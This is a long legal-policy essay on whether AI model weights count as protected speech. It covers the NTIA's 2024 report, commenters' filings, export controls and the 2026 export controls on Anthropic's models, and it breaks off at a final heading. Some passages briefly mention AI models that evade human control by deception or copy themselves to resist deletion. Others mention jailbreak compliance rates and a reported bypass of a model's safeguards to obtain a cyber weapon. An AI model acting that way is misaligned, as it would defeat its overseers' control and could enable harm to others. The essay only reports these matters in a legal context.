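Salib and colleagues would give users of AI models less protection than users of video games get. The makers of a story-based game want to convey something in particular, whereas developers build general models to say almost anything. ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a beetle that OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing about. The three professors regard such models as tools for expression, and they think the First Amendment protects tools less than speech itself. But they agree that courts would rightly strike down a law forbidding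 AI systems to criticise the government.

Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) go further in *Intentionally Unintentional*, arguing that a model's outputs are not speech because the model has no intentions, so users cannot claim a free speech right to receive them. If courts agreed, a user challenging a ban would need another argument, such as that it stopped her from writing something of her own. Trevino and Nikolich, by contrast, present their view as compatible with listeners' rights to AI outputs. A court could therefore refuse to protect weights without denying that users have rights.

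### What "general" leaves protected

Rozenshtein argued only against a general right to distribute weights. He would still protect the rights of users, as well as the research papers and human-readable source code that people use to develop models. He would also apply the First Amendment if somebody distributed weights to express a view, such as opposition to AI regulation. Even then, he expected the government to win if its rule met the test the Supreme Court had applied to draft-card burning.

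A developer would lose the presumption that releasing weights is speech and would have to show that its own release was expressive. It would also have little chance of getting a restriction struck down for everyone. Judge Nelson took a similar position on encryption software in his *Bernstein* dissent. The presumption matters most for licensing, because the First Amendment normally requires procedural safeguards only when a licence restricts speech, though other laws might require them anyway.

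A lawful ban on releasing weights might do little to stop rivals from catching up, because they could still learn from published research. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, argued in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024) that knowledge of how to design and train models can have a more lasting effect than the release of any weights. He noted that leading Chinese laboratories had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to train their own models to a similar standard. Restricting research would probably be harder to defend in court, however. Mark and Scher think a licence requirement for releasing models would probably survive even if the First Amendment applied, but they expect much more difficulty with a law that classified AI research as secret.

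Salib and colleagues also argued that restrictions could survive even if a court found weights partly expressive. They were defending SB 1047, a California bill the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to certify that they had reasonably excluded extremely hazardous capabilities, such as helping to make mass-casualty biological weapons. Developers who could not certify this would have had to take precautions that are probably impossible with open weights. The professors thought the bill would pass intermediate scrutiny because preventing a catastrophe is clearly a substantial government interest and the bill focused on hazardous capabilities.

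One objection is that the bill resembles a ban on fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. The comparison fits a limit on computing power better than a test of dangerous abilities, because officials can enforce a fire ban without considering what a fire expresses.

The professors also suggested that hazardous outputs might belong to a category of speech the government may restrict, such as speech that materially assists foreign terrorists. But the law in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* covered only support given to designated groups or coordinated with them, and a developer that posts weights for everyone is not coordinating with anyone. The professors' argument for intermediate scrutiny is safer because it does not depend on extending *Holder*.

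### G.S. Hans's prediction

G.S. Hans, a law professor at Cornell, submitted a comment about the lawsuits that regulation might provoke. The NTIA quotes his prediction that regulated AI companies "may rely upon the reasoning" of *Bernstein* to challenge export restrictions on weights. In the quoted sentence, he does not say whether the companies would be right or whether courts should agree with them. The NTIA introduced the quotation with "cf.", which lawyers use for a source that supports a point only by comparison, so it is a mistake to count Hans among those who claimed that weights are protected.

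Hans's wording also fits a withdrawn opinion, which binds no court but whose reasoning a company can still use. A company could claim free speech rights as Bernstein did, but a judge might find it harder to see a commercial release as part of a scientific conversation.

The NTIA credited Hans with outlining possible First Amendment challenges to other rules, including transparency and content moderation requirements. A developer could bring some of these challenges, such as an objection to compelled disclosure, without arguing that weights are speech.

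Rozenshtein's expectation about transparency has proved sound, as xAI's lawsuit over California's training data law shows. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) call California an early test case and warn that such laws may conflict with the First Amendment. They also report that a bipartisan House bill would require similar disclosures nationally. Companies may therefore keep bringing free speech cases about AI even if he is right about weights.

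### Filings that favoured restrictions

Of the organisations that wanted the government to limit open weights or prepare to, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security came closest to addressing free speech. Its *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) asked the NTIA to consider narrow export controls on future models that could help somebody start a pandemic, but said the Commerce Department should not impose any yet. The center thought the department could conceivably use its existing powers to stop people from posting dangerous weights, and cited a paper by Doni Bloomfield, who later wrote the June article with Salib and Rozenshtein.

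The comment never mentions the First Amendment, but it calls earlier attempts to control open software a "cautionary tale" about legal and practical difficulties. One footnote cites *Junger* and the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion. Another cites a dispute over files for 3D-printing guns, in which the Fifth Circuit declined in 2016 to suspend the government's restrictions during the lawsuit. The center evidently knew about the constitutional problem but did not discuss how to solve it.

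The center's proposal would still be easier to defend in court than a broad ban. The center wanted policy to focus on models that would make it substantially easier to bring back extinct viruses or create new pathogens capable of starting a pandemic. It asked the NTIA to consider which abilities would justify controls, how to limit controls to the most worrying models, and whether people could get similar models from places outside American or allied control. A judge would consider much the same questions. But the Australia Group, through which countries coordinate such controls, exempts software in the public domain, so a control on openly posted weights might go further than current international practice.

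The center acknowledged that in several small studies, people using leading language models had not planned biological attacks significantly better than people with only a search engine. In an OpenAI study, experts with access to GPT-4 scored higher on all five measures, but the differences were not statistically significant. The center argued that these studies provided little evidence about future models or models trained on virology. With such evidence, the government would have struggled in 2024 to prove that open weights caused real harm. This is consistent with the center's advice to prepare controls without imposing them.

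The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, argued in its *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) that developers should release weights only if they can be confident that this will not cause significant harm. It accepted that current models probably could not cause a catastrophe and that openness helped outside researchers. Its answers about risks, testing and regaining control of released models treated publication purely as a safety decision and did not discuss free speech.

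If weights are speech, MIRI's rule has a serious problem, because the government would normally have to justify stopping publication. MIRI also told the NTIA that there was no reliable way to rule out dangerous abilities, even after training, so a developer might never be able to meet the standard. Salib and colleagues, who defended restrictions, thought a rule might fail even a lenient legal test if officials deliberately set a safety standard that nobody could meet. MIRI instead wanted better safety tests, but a court might still ask whether any developer could comply.

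MIRI also pointed to research on models designed to be hard to fine-tune for harmful tasks, and on models that run only on particular hardware. If these methods worked, they might make some releases safer, but a developer challenging a ban could also cite them as a less restrictive alternative.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group, made a similar request in its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), which recommended better forecasting of highly capable AI and called for keeping the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. CAIP's summary of its position does not explain what legal power the government would use or how the First Amendment might limit it.

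Two of Withers's points would help a government lawyer, though he did not make a constitutional argument either. He wrote that the internal workings of AI models are "certainly not human-readable", unlike code that people write. His concern was security, because outsiders cannot find and fix a flaw in weights as easily as in ordinary software. But the observation also supports Rozenshtein's claim that people do not communicate through weights. Withers also warned that Chinese laboratories could download models that American chip controls might prevent them from training. The government could cite this risk as a reason, unrelated to the content of a model's output, for restricting weights.

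## How the July 2024 report handled the speech arguments

In its report of 30 July 2024, the NTIA took no position on whether model weights are speech. It discussed the First Amendment in a few sentences and three endnotes, and left the constitutional question to whoever might propose a restriction later.

### The recommendation and the reason for it

The NTIA weighed three policies: restricting the weights of dual-use foundation models, monitoring the models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring and wrote that the government "should not restrict the wide availability of model weights" for these models "at this time". It recommended that federal agencies instead collect evidence of risks and benefits, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the evidence crosses one. The NTIA kept the option of restricting "certain future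 classes" of weights if the government judged that the risks sufficiently outweighed the benefits.

The agency's own summaries vary slightly. In a fact sheet issued the same day, the NTIA (2024) advised against restrictions "for currently available systems". In a press release, the NTIA (2024) advised the government to refrain from "immediately" restricting weights. A model released in August 2024 would fall outside the fact sheet's advice but within the report's, which applied until the government changed its policy. The difference had little practical effect, since none of the advice was binding.

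The reason was a lack of evidence about marginal risk, which the NTIA defined strictly. To meet the definition, open models had to pose more risk than closed models, dual-use foundation models had to pose more risk than smaller models and other technologies such as search engines, and future releases had to add to the risk from weights that were already public.

By that standard, the evidence was weak. The NTIA found that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than people could get from the internet. It could not tell how much open weights added to the danger of cyberattacks. It did find a clear increase in harm from sexual images of children and of people who had not consented, and open models were already being used to make them. But those models had far fewer than 10 billion parameters, so a restriction on dual-use foundation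 models would not have covered them.

The NTIA concluded that the evidence was not enough to justify restrictions in 2024 or to rule them out permanently. It said a ban would make the missing evidence harder to gather, because outsiders learn about the technology by studying open models. It also acknowledged that if the government waited, proof of danger might arrive only after a dangerous model was public, when a restriction could do little. To address this, it proposed monitoring the leading closed models, since open ones were likely to match their abilities within months or years.

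### The passages on the First Amendment

The report's main text mentions the First Amendment twice, on pages 37 and 45. On page 37, the NTIA listed the drawbacks of restrictions. It asserted most of these itself, writing for example that restrictions "would impede transparency into advanced AI models". At the end of the list, it reported that "some commenters" thought the First Amendment would protect sharing weights, much as "some courts" had protected open-source software. It did not say whether it agreed. Its description of the rulings is also imprecise, because the courts protected source code as a form of expression, whether or not it was open source.

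In note 235, attached to that sentence, the NTIA cited CDT, the Abundance Institute and Mozilla for the speech argument, Hans for comparison, and Rozenshtein against it. It quoted the Abundance Institute, Mozilla and Hans but gave only the title of Rozenshtein's article, so the note includes the argument that weights may resemble object code but not Rozenshtein's reasons for rejecting the comparison. The NTIA ended the note by saying that other rules about open models, such as transparency requirements, might also face constitutional challenges.

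The NTIA came closest to a legal opinion of its own in note 265. The note supports a sentence on page 43, where the NTIA advised agencies to consider the "legal and international enforcement challenges" of restrictions when they set thresholds. In the note, the NTIA wrote that restrictions based on "non-expressive activity", such as a model's demonstrated capability to evade human control, would face fewer legal challenges than those based on expressive activity. It added that courts would have to determine "which, if any, model weight restrictions counted as expressive speech".

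That last phrase is muddled, since a restriction is never speech. The NTIA presumably meant that courts would have to decide which restrictions burden speech. The main idea is sound, though, and matches CDT's advice to regulate what a model does rather than the content it produces. If the government restricted a model because it could copy itself to other computers and resist deletion, its reason would be unrelated to anyone's message. The test from the draft-card case requires that kind of reason, and having one could help the government even if a court held that weights are speech.

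The NTIA thought a restriction aimed at models that evade human control would be the easiest to defend in law. Executive Order 14110 described this danger as evasion "through means of deception or obfuscation", and a model that deceives its operators may do so in words, so the restriction could still raise a speech objection. The government would have a good reply, that it wanted to keep control of the machine and not to suppress its output. The lack of evidence was a bigger problem in 2024. In an endnote, the NTIA called evasion of control an "as-yet speculative" risk that it could not meaningfully discuss in depth, so the restriction would have been one of the hardest to support with facts at the time. People can more easily test whether a model can explain how to build a weapon, but restricting that ability is harder to defend in law because the ability consists of giving information.

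On page 45 the NTIA advised the government to consult legal scholars, including First Amendment experts, about the constitutional implications of "intervening or failing to intervene". The mention of failing to intervene is odd, because First Amendment experts would have far more to say about intervening. The Constitution seldom requires the government to protect people from each other. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), for instance, the Supreme Court held that a county had not violated the Constitution by failing to protect a boy from his violent father.

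Later on the same page, the NTIA wrote that agencies should keep other measures available for when restrictions on weights "are not justified or legally permissible". It thereby accepted that some restrictions might be unlawful, but did not say which ones, or whether the Constitution or a lack of statutory power would prevent them. It also wrote that limits on access to models "should require significant evidence of risk". It cited the burden on "the open-weight model ecosystem", meaning the people and companies that build on open models, but did not mention their right to speak.

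On page 46, the NTIA stated that anyone considering the scope of restrictions on open model weights would need "legal and constitutional analysis". It did not provide that analysis, and referred readers in note 283 to the last two pages of CDT's comment. It also declined to examine the government's existing legal powers in detail. The only statute it named as a possible basis for restrictions was the Export Administration Act, most of which Congress had repealed in 2018 when it passed a replacement.

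### Speech questions the NTIA did not discuss

Several other passages raise free speech questions that the NTIA did not address. The agency wanted the government to encourage audits and disclosures and to compel them where appropriate. It also wanted the results of some pre-release tests made public as far as possible. It warned that compelled disclosure could be intrusive and expose trade secrets, but did not mention in the main text that the First Amendment also limits compelled speech, a point Hans and CDT had both raised.

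The NTIA's list of alternatives to restricting weights included better content moderation on online platforms, interface designs that flag possible misinformation, and "minimizing the reach of disinformation campaigns". Platforms can do these things voluntarily, but officials who pressure them to do so may break the law. Two months before the report appeared, the Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. The Court let the association proceed with its claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with the group.

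The NTIA's alternatives also included limiting access to datasets about weapons. The government can keep its own data secret, but a ban on publishing privately held data might be harder to defend than a ban on publishing weights. The main objection to treating weights as speech is that people can't read them, and that would not apply to a table of results about a pathogen.

The NTIA also suggested measuring "confabulation or racial bias" as indicators of risk, and it discussed misinformation as a possible harm of open models. Confabulation is a model's tendency to invent facts. If a high score on either measure could trigger a restriction, the restriction would depend on the content of the model's output. The First Amendment protects many false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals. A restriction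 based on these measures would probably face strict scrutiny, if the First Amendment applied to it at all.

The NTIA's discussion of foreign policy touched on an issue that bears on readers' rights, though the agency did not make the connection. It pointed out that a country that bans open weights while others allow them must stop its citizens from downloading them from other countries, and would have to restrict certain websites. The NTIA was referring to foreign governments, but the United States would face the same problem if it banned weights that remained available in France. Blocking the websites would invite comparison with the Post Office's scheme for communist mail in *Lamont v. Postmaster General*.

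The NTIA counted expression among the benefits of open models, writing that access to them leads to "artistic expressions" that enrich the cultural landscape and reflect diverse perspectives. A large enough risk can outweigh a benefit, whereas treating expression as a constitutional right would require the government to justify the restriction first.

| Measure the NTIA discussed | What it wrote about free speech | Question it left open |
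|---|---|---|
| Banning the release of weights | Some commenters object; constitutional analysis needed | Whether weights are speech, and which test applies |
| Requiring government approval before release | The same general call for analysis | Prior restraint, deadlines and access to a judge |
| Ordering hosting sites to exclude restricted weights | The same general call for analysis | Whether hosts and downloaders have claims of their own |
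| Compelling audits and disclosures | An endnote mentioning Hans's comment | How far the government may compel speech |
| Improving content moderation | The same endnote | When official encouragement becomes coercion |
| Limiting access to weapons datasets | Nothing | Whether readable data has a stronger claim than weights |

### What commenters had wanted

Chilson and Whitehair had asked the NTIA to acknowledge clear First Amendment constraints. The NTIA instead included a sentence noting that some commenters believed such constraints existed. It was right not to go further, because no court had ruled on model weights and Rozenshtein's article showed that informed lawyers disagreed.

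An assessment of each policy option would have been more useful, and the NTIA has less excuse for omitting it. CDT had ranked policies and listed features that would make a rule safer, and the NTIA could have tested both without deciding whether weights are speech. Instead, it listed pre-release licensing as a possible intervention on page 45 without mentioning the procedural safeguards that CDT thought essential.

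The executive order had asked the NTIA for policy advice, and a telecommunications agency has no special authority on the Constitution. The Justice Department would normally advise on whether a proposed restriction was lawful, and it would want to see the text first. The NTIA therefore had reason not to decide whether restrictions would be constitutional, but it could still have given legislators more help in drafting a rule that might survive a court challenge.

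### Whether the argument changed the outcome

The passages on speech may show that the NTIA recommended against restrictions partly because it feared losing in court, or they may only record an argument that commenters had made.

Note 265 is the best evidence that the argument had some influence. The NTIA drew the distinction between expressive and non-expressive activity without attributing it to any commenter, so it had evidently considered how a restriction would fare in court. It also told agencies to weigh "relevant legal considerations" when choosing thresholds and responses. However, these passages concern the design of future restrictions and do not show that legal risk affected the July 2024 decision not to restrict weights.

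The NTIA's stated reasoning explains that decision without the First Amendment. The recommendation would still follow from the lack of evidence if the sentence on page 37 about commenters were removed. The citations also support this reading. The NTIA quoted 17 comments in a single endnote to show support for an analysis of marginal risk, but quoted three on free speech. If it had believed that the Constitution seriously limited restrictions, it would probably have attached that condition to the option it preserved, but it made the option depend on risks and benefits.

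Officials gave no legal reason in public either. In the press release, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of responsible innovation and American leadership, and NTIA head Alan Davidson spoke of competition, innovation and risk. Davidson gave the Associated Press a fuller explanation (O'Brien, 2024, *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now*). He said there had been "a strong narrative about risk" a year earlier, and described the report as a more balanced view that recognised the real benefits of openness.

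The report's silence is weak evidence of what officials privately believed. The NTIA is part of the Commerce Department, which runs export controls. If the NTIA had declared weights to be protected speech, developers would have quoted the statement against the department in court. Internal drafts might show that lawyers shaped the recommendation. On the published record, though, the NTIA seems to have noted the speech argument, used a little of it to advise on future rules, and decided the main question on other grounds.

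The groups that welcomed the report did not press the free speech argument. Public Knowledge and New America's Open Technology Institute had both signed the joint letter warning that export controls might be unconstitutional, but neither mentioned free speech in its statement on the report. Nick Garcia of Public Knowledge praised the NTIA for finding that concrete evidence did not support many of the supposed reasons for restrictions. In the Open Technology Institute's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024), Prem Trivedi praised the focus on marginal risk. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and research institutions that includes IBM and Meta, welcomed the recommendation and emphasised innovation, economic growth and AI safety.

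Even the ACLU's response that September, *NTIA's Balanced Approach* (Venzke, 2024), made no First Amendment argument. Venzke, a senior policy counsel at the ACLU, supported gathering evidence before imposing "flat bans" and preferred to deal with harmful uses through civil rights law, testing, audits and privacy legislation. All these groups had got the result they wanted, so they had no restriction to challenge and little reason to start a constitutional dispute.

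### Evidence of risk and narrow tailoring

The NTIA's approach to restricting open models is much like free speech law. It wanted significant evidence before the government restricted access, just as *Turner Broadcasting* requires the government to show that the harms it fears are real. It asked agencies to consider whether measures "downstream" of the weights, such as controls on a harmful use, would address a risk better. Courts applying strict scrutiny similarly ask about less restrictive alternatives. The NTIA also warned against treating open models more strictly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits, much as judges distrust a rule that singles out one source of a danger.

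But the NTIA did not take these requirements from free speech law. It based its analysis of marginal risk on its instructions from the President and on commenters' broad agreement that the approach was appropriate, and it cited policy work by Kapoor and colleagues. The only speech ruling it named was *Bernstein*, in its quotation from Hans. Free speech arguments may have had some indirect influence, because CDT and the signers of the joint letter argued for both free speech and narrow, evidence-based policy. However, many commenters wanted evidence of marginal risk without mentioning the Constitution.

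The NTIA's test can also lead to a different result from a court's. The NTIA would consider intervening once marginal risks "substantially outweigh" marginal benefits. Suppose a ban on a class of models would prevent $10 billion of harm and cost businesses and researchers $2 billion. The ban would pass that comparison, but a judge applying strict scrutiny would still strike it down if a control on laboratory supplies would prevent the same harm without stopping anybody from publishing. The NTIA told agencies to consider such alternatives but did not require them to choose one.

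A restriction that fails the NTIA's comparison might still survive intermediate scrutiny, because a judge applying that test does not add up the business a rule would destroy. The NTIA also counted only risks beyond those of weights already released, whereas the *Corley* court upheld the ban on posting DeCSS even though hundreds of websites already had it.

The two approaches also treat uncertainty differently. The NTIA found the evidence insufficient either way and chose to wait, partly because waiting would produce more evidence. Another administration could look at the same evidence and choose caution, because a release cannot be undone. If weights are speech, the government carries the burden of proof and cannot restrict them on insufficient evidence.

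This makes the report useful to both sides in a future lawsuit. A developer could cite it as the government's admission that in 2024 it lacked the evidence to justify restrictions. The government could answer that the finding covered the models of that time and was of little use in judging later ones, as the NTIA acknowledged. If agencies had carried out the monitoring the report recommended, they would also have built the kind of record a court would want.

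### Restricting weights or restricting materials

In an appendix, the NTIA worked through an example in which a foundation model helps someone build a weapon. It proposed tracking how much expertise the person would still need and how easily they could get the materials. A grid matched each combination with possible responses. The government could restrict open weights and access to closed models for specific classes of models, restrict the materials, or impose security controls on fine-tuning closed models through an API.

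| Source of the materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights or materials | Materials |
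| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights or materials | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Weights | Weights | Nothing | Nothing |

The NTIA spelled out one case, in which somebody with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon with materials from a specialist supplier who faced no legal restrictions. It said the government should then consider restricting either the models or the materials. Restricting weights appears in eleven of the sixteen combinations, and in nine of those the NTIA also listed restricting materials as an alternative. A developer fighting a ban could use the grid to argue that the government had identified an alternative that burdens no speech.

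The argument would be strongest under strict scrutiny, which might apply if the law defined the restricted models by the information they provide. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Supreme Court blocked a law against sexual material on commercial websites because the government had not shown that filtering software would protect children less well. The government would likewise have to prove that controlling the materials would work less well than restricting the weights. It might manage this for a chemical that thousands of shops sell for ordinary purposes, but it would struggle with a substance that has only a few specialist suppliers.

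Inconvenience to shoppers would be a weak answer. Congress dealt with a similar problem in 2006, when it made shops keep cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, an ingredient of methamphetamine, behind the counter and record who bought them. That law inconvenienced millions of people with colds, but it did not stop anyone from publishing.

Under intermediate scrutiny, the government could still restrict the weights if doing so prevented weapons more effectively than controls on materials alone and did not burden substantially more speech than necessary. But *McCullen v. Coakley*, the abortion clinic case, requires the government to show that it seriously considered less intrusive tools, which would be hard if it had never tried to regulate the suppliers. The White House had begun to use this kind of tool in April 2024, with a framework under which federally funded researchers would buy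 synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders.

The NTIA's version of the restriction would also cover closed models. This would protect the government from the complaint that it was singling out open models, but it would burden users more, because they could not turn to a closed model with the same abilities.

If the government used a licence or a court order to stop publication in advance, the availability of alternatives would weaken its legal case considerably. In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), a judge had barred reporters from publishing a murder suspect's confession before his trial. The Supreme Court overturned the order, partly because the judge had not shown that other measures, such as moving the trial, would fail to keep the jury unbiased.

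If weights are not speech and no user has a valid speech claim, courts would ask only whether the restriction was a rational way to pursue a legitimate purpose. The government could restrict weights, materials or both without having to show that it had chosen the better option.

The government would have its best case in the two combinations for which the NTIA listed only restricting weights. In both, the law already regulates the materials heavily, yet a model would let a hobbyist or an average person make the weapon. The government could show that it had tried the less restrictive tool, regulating materials, and that the danger remained. A developer might still point to a narrower law on information. Since 1999 it has been a federal crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction while intending, or knowing that the other person intends, to commit a violent crime with it. But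 that law does not cover a developer who posts weights for everyone without such intent or knowledge, so it would do little to stop the release of a dangerous model.

A court should give the grid limited weight, because the NTIA said it was illustrating how a decision might work, not proposing particular thresholds or responses. The example also depends on the weapon being a physical object, whereas cyberattacks need no special materials. For cyberattacks, the NTIA suggested making potential target systems more resilient, and a government lawyer could more easily argue that this was not enough.

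## Export rules and court rulings that bore on the arguments, 2024 to 2026

Less than six months after the NTIA's report, the Commerce Department issued the first federal controls on model weights, but they covered only closed models, and it withdrew them in May 2025. In June 2026 it used its export powers to make Anthropic withdraw two closed models, and this time someone objected on free speech grounds. Court rulings also undermined some assumptions commenters had made in 2024, including CDT's premise that the federal appeals courts consistently treat code as expressive.

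### A control on closed weights only

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule on advanced chips and model weights. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the control on weights applied to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". A company would generally have needed a licence to send such a model's weights abroad if training it had taken more than 10^26 operations.

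The department did not restrict published weights, regardless of the model's size. It based this decision on policy rather than constitutional law, judging that the economic and social benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. The NTIA had reasoned in much the same way, and the department could have revised its position as the evidence changed.

Because of the exclusion, a company might have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to publish them. This makes little sense as security policy, though it fits the older export regulations, which generally exempt published information. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes that exemption as a way of codifying First Amendment values. The exclusion also avoided the strongest speech objection to the rule, because a company that privately sends secret weights to a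 customer is not communicating with the public.

The rule took effect on the day it was announced, as Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025) notes, but companies did not have to comply with its licensing requirements until 15 May. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. Developers therefore had little reason to challenge the control on weights in court.

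President Trump had already rescinded Executive Order 14110, under which the NTIA had written its report. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 was friendlier to open models than the report. It treated the choice between open and closed release as fundamentally up to the developer, called for a supportive environment for open models, and directed the NTIA to help smaller businesses adopt them. But the plan was a statement of policy, so developers could not enforce it in court and a later president could drop it.

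It is unclear whether any agency built the monitoring that the NTIA had recommended. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did some of this work, publishing tests of open-weight models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, in September 2025. Under a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure DeepSeek model tested complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. But these rates do not measure how much harm a model adds, and the NTIA had also wanted agencies to set thresholds in advance. In June 2026 the government was still at an early stage. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) reports that a new order directed national security agencies to create a framework for evaluating AI risks.

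### The order to Anthropic

Trump signed that order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to certain new models up to 30 days before other partners. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or preclearance for developing or distributing models.

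Ten days later the Commerce Department used its export powers to require a licence anyway. In a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, it told Anthropic to get one before exporting or transferring two models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this step unprecedented. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

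The two sides disagreed about the danger, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

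Neither model was open-weight, so the legal argument was largely about whether answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting the model. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that it probably does not, because the regulations define an export inside the United States as a "release" of technology or source code, and users never see either.

Open weights are in a worse position than Fable on that point, because their developer could not use Anthropic's best statutory argument. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. A foreigner who downloads them has received what the regulations were written to control.

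An open developer could instead rely on the exemption for published software. It covers material that people can obtain and pass on freely, and weights posted for anyone to download fit that description well. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have used the exemption too, but that seems doubtful because nobody outside the company had a copy of Fable to pass on, although millions of people had used it. An open developer would still have to check its licence, since a limit on who may redistribute the weights could take them outside the exemption.

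The department could also narrow the exemption. In 2020 it took over the control of most files for 3D-printing guns and amended the exemption so that printer-ready files stay under export control even when somebody posts them online. A similar amendment for weights would lead to a lawsuit over free speech, because the government would then be stopping people from publishing.

A letter like the one to Anthropic would be especially vulnerable in such a suit. Rozenshtein calls the Anthropic letter "standardless", though he doubts that weights are speech in general. It came without public criteria or notice, defects like those Judge Fletcher found in the encryption rules. If weights are speech, a court would probably treat a letter forbidding a developer to post them as an invalid prior restraint.

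The government could not wait until after an open model's publication either, because a letter to the developer would then affect only the developer's own copy. Anthropic, by contrast, turned its models off within hours and restored them less than three weeks later.

The voluntary system could also pressure developers into complying. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent booksellers lists of objectionable books, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship, even though the commission had not formally ordered any bookseller to comply. A request for 30 days' early access is much milder, but a developer that had watched Anthropic refuse a request and then lose two products might not feel free to say no. The request could then become the kind of informal licence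 that CDT had warned about in 2024.

### Who raised free speech

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represented Bernstein and signed the 2024 joint letter, objected to the controls on Anthropic under the heading "Decades Later, Code Is Still Speech". EFF argued that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns as restricting encryption did, and that export controls without clear and fair standards are especially suspect. It accepted that the dangers of advanced AI might eventually justify limited rules. EFF mistakenly attributed the controls to an executive order; they came from a Commerce Department letter.

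The encryption cases support this objection only loosely. Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish their programs. Anthropic keeps its weights secret and sells its models' output, so the controls did not stop it from publishing any code. EFF's comparison with encryption would fit a ban on open weights much better than the controls that prompted it. Its stronger point was that "freedom of expression requires access to these tools", a claim on behalf of users.

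EFF made a second First Amendment argument, about the Pentagon's separate decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It told a court that the Pentagon was punishing the company for publicly refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A judge had already temporarily blocked the sanctions. If officials restricted an open model because its developer had criticised them, the developer could sue for retaliation even if a court regarded the weights as ordinary equipment rather than speech. It would have to prove the motive, which would be hard if the rule covered all developers.

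Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, filed the lawsuit over the June controls on 23 June. Its developers include Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". MLex's summary, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), lists claims under the statutes on export control, emergency powers and administrative procedure, but none under the First Amendment. Anderson, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Security*, mention "constitutional concerns" without naming them, so the complaint may contain a speech claim that the summary leaves out.

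Legion did make one argument with roots in free speech. The emergency powers statute forbids the President to use it to restrict "informational materials", and the Harvard Law Review essay reports that Legion applied the term to Anthropic's models. Congress added this limit in 1988 and broadened it in 1994, when it listed CD-ROMs among the examples. Because CD-ROMs can be read only by machine, a developer of open weights could argue that Congress protected information in machine-readable form, and might win without a ruling on the Constitution. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on the same limit when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok.

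The argument has a serious gap because the limit does not apply to the export control statute the department probably relied on. Congress also exempted decisions under that statute from most of the usual rules for challenging agencies in court. Constitutional claims can still go ahead, so the First Amendment could matter more to a developer fighting an export control than to one fighting an ordinary regulation. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so most of what the company was asking a court to do was no longer needed.

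### Editorial judgement after *Moody*

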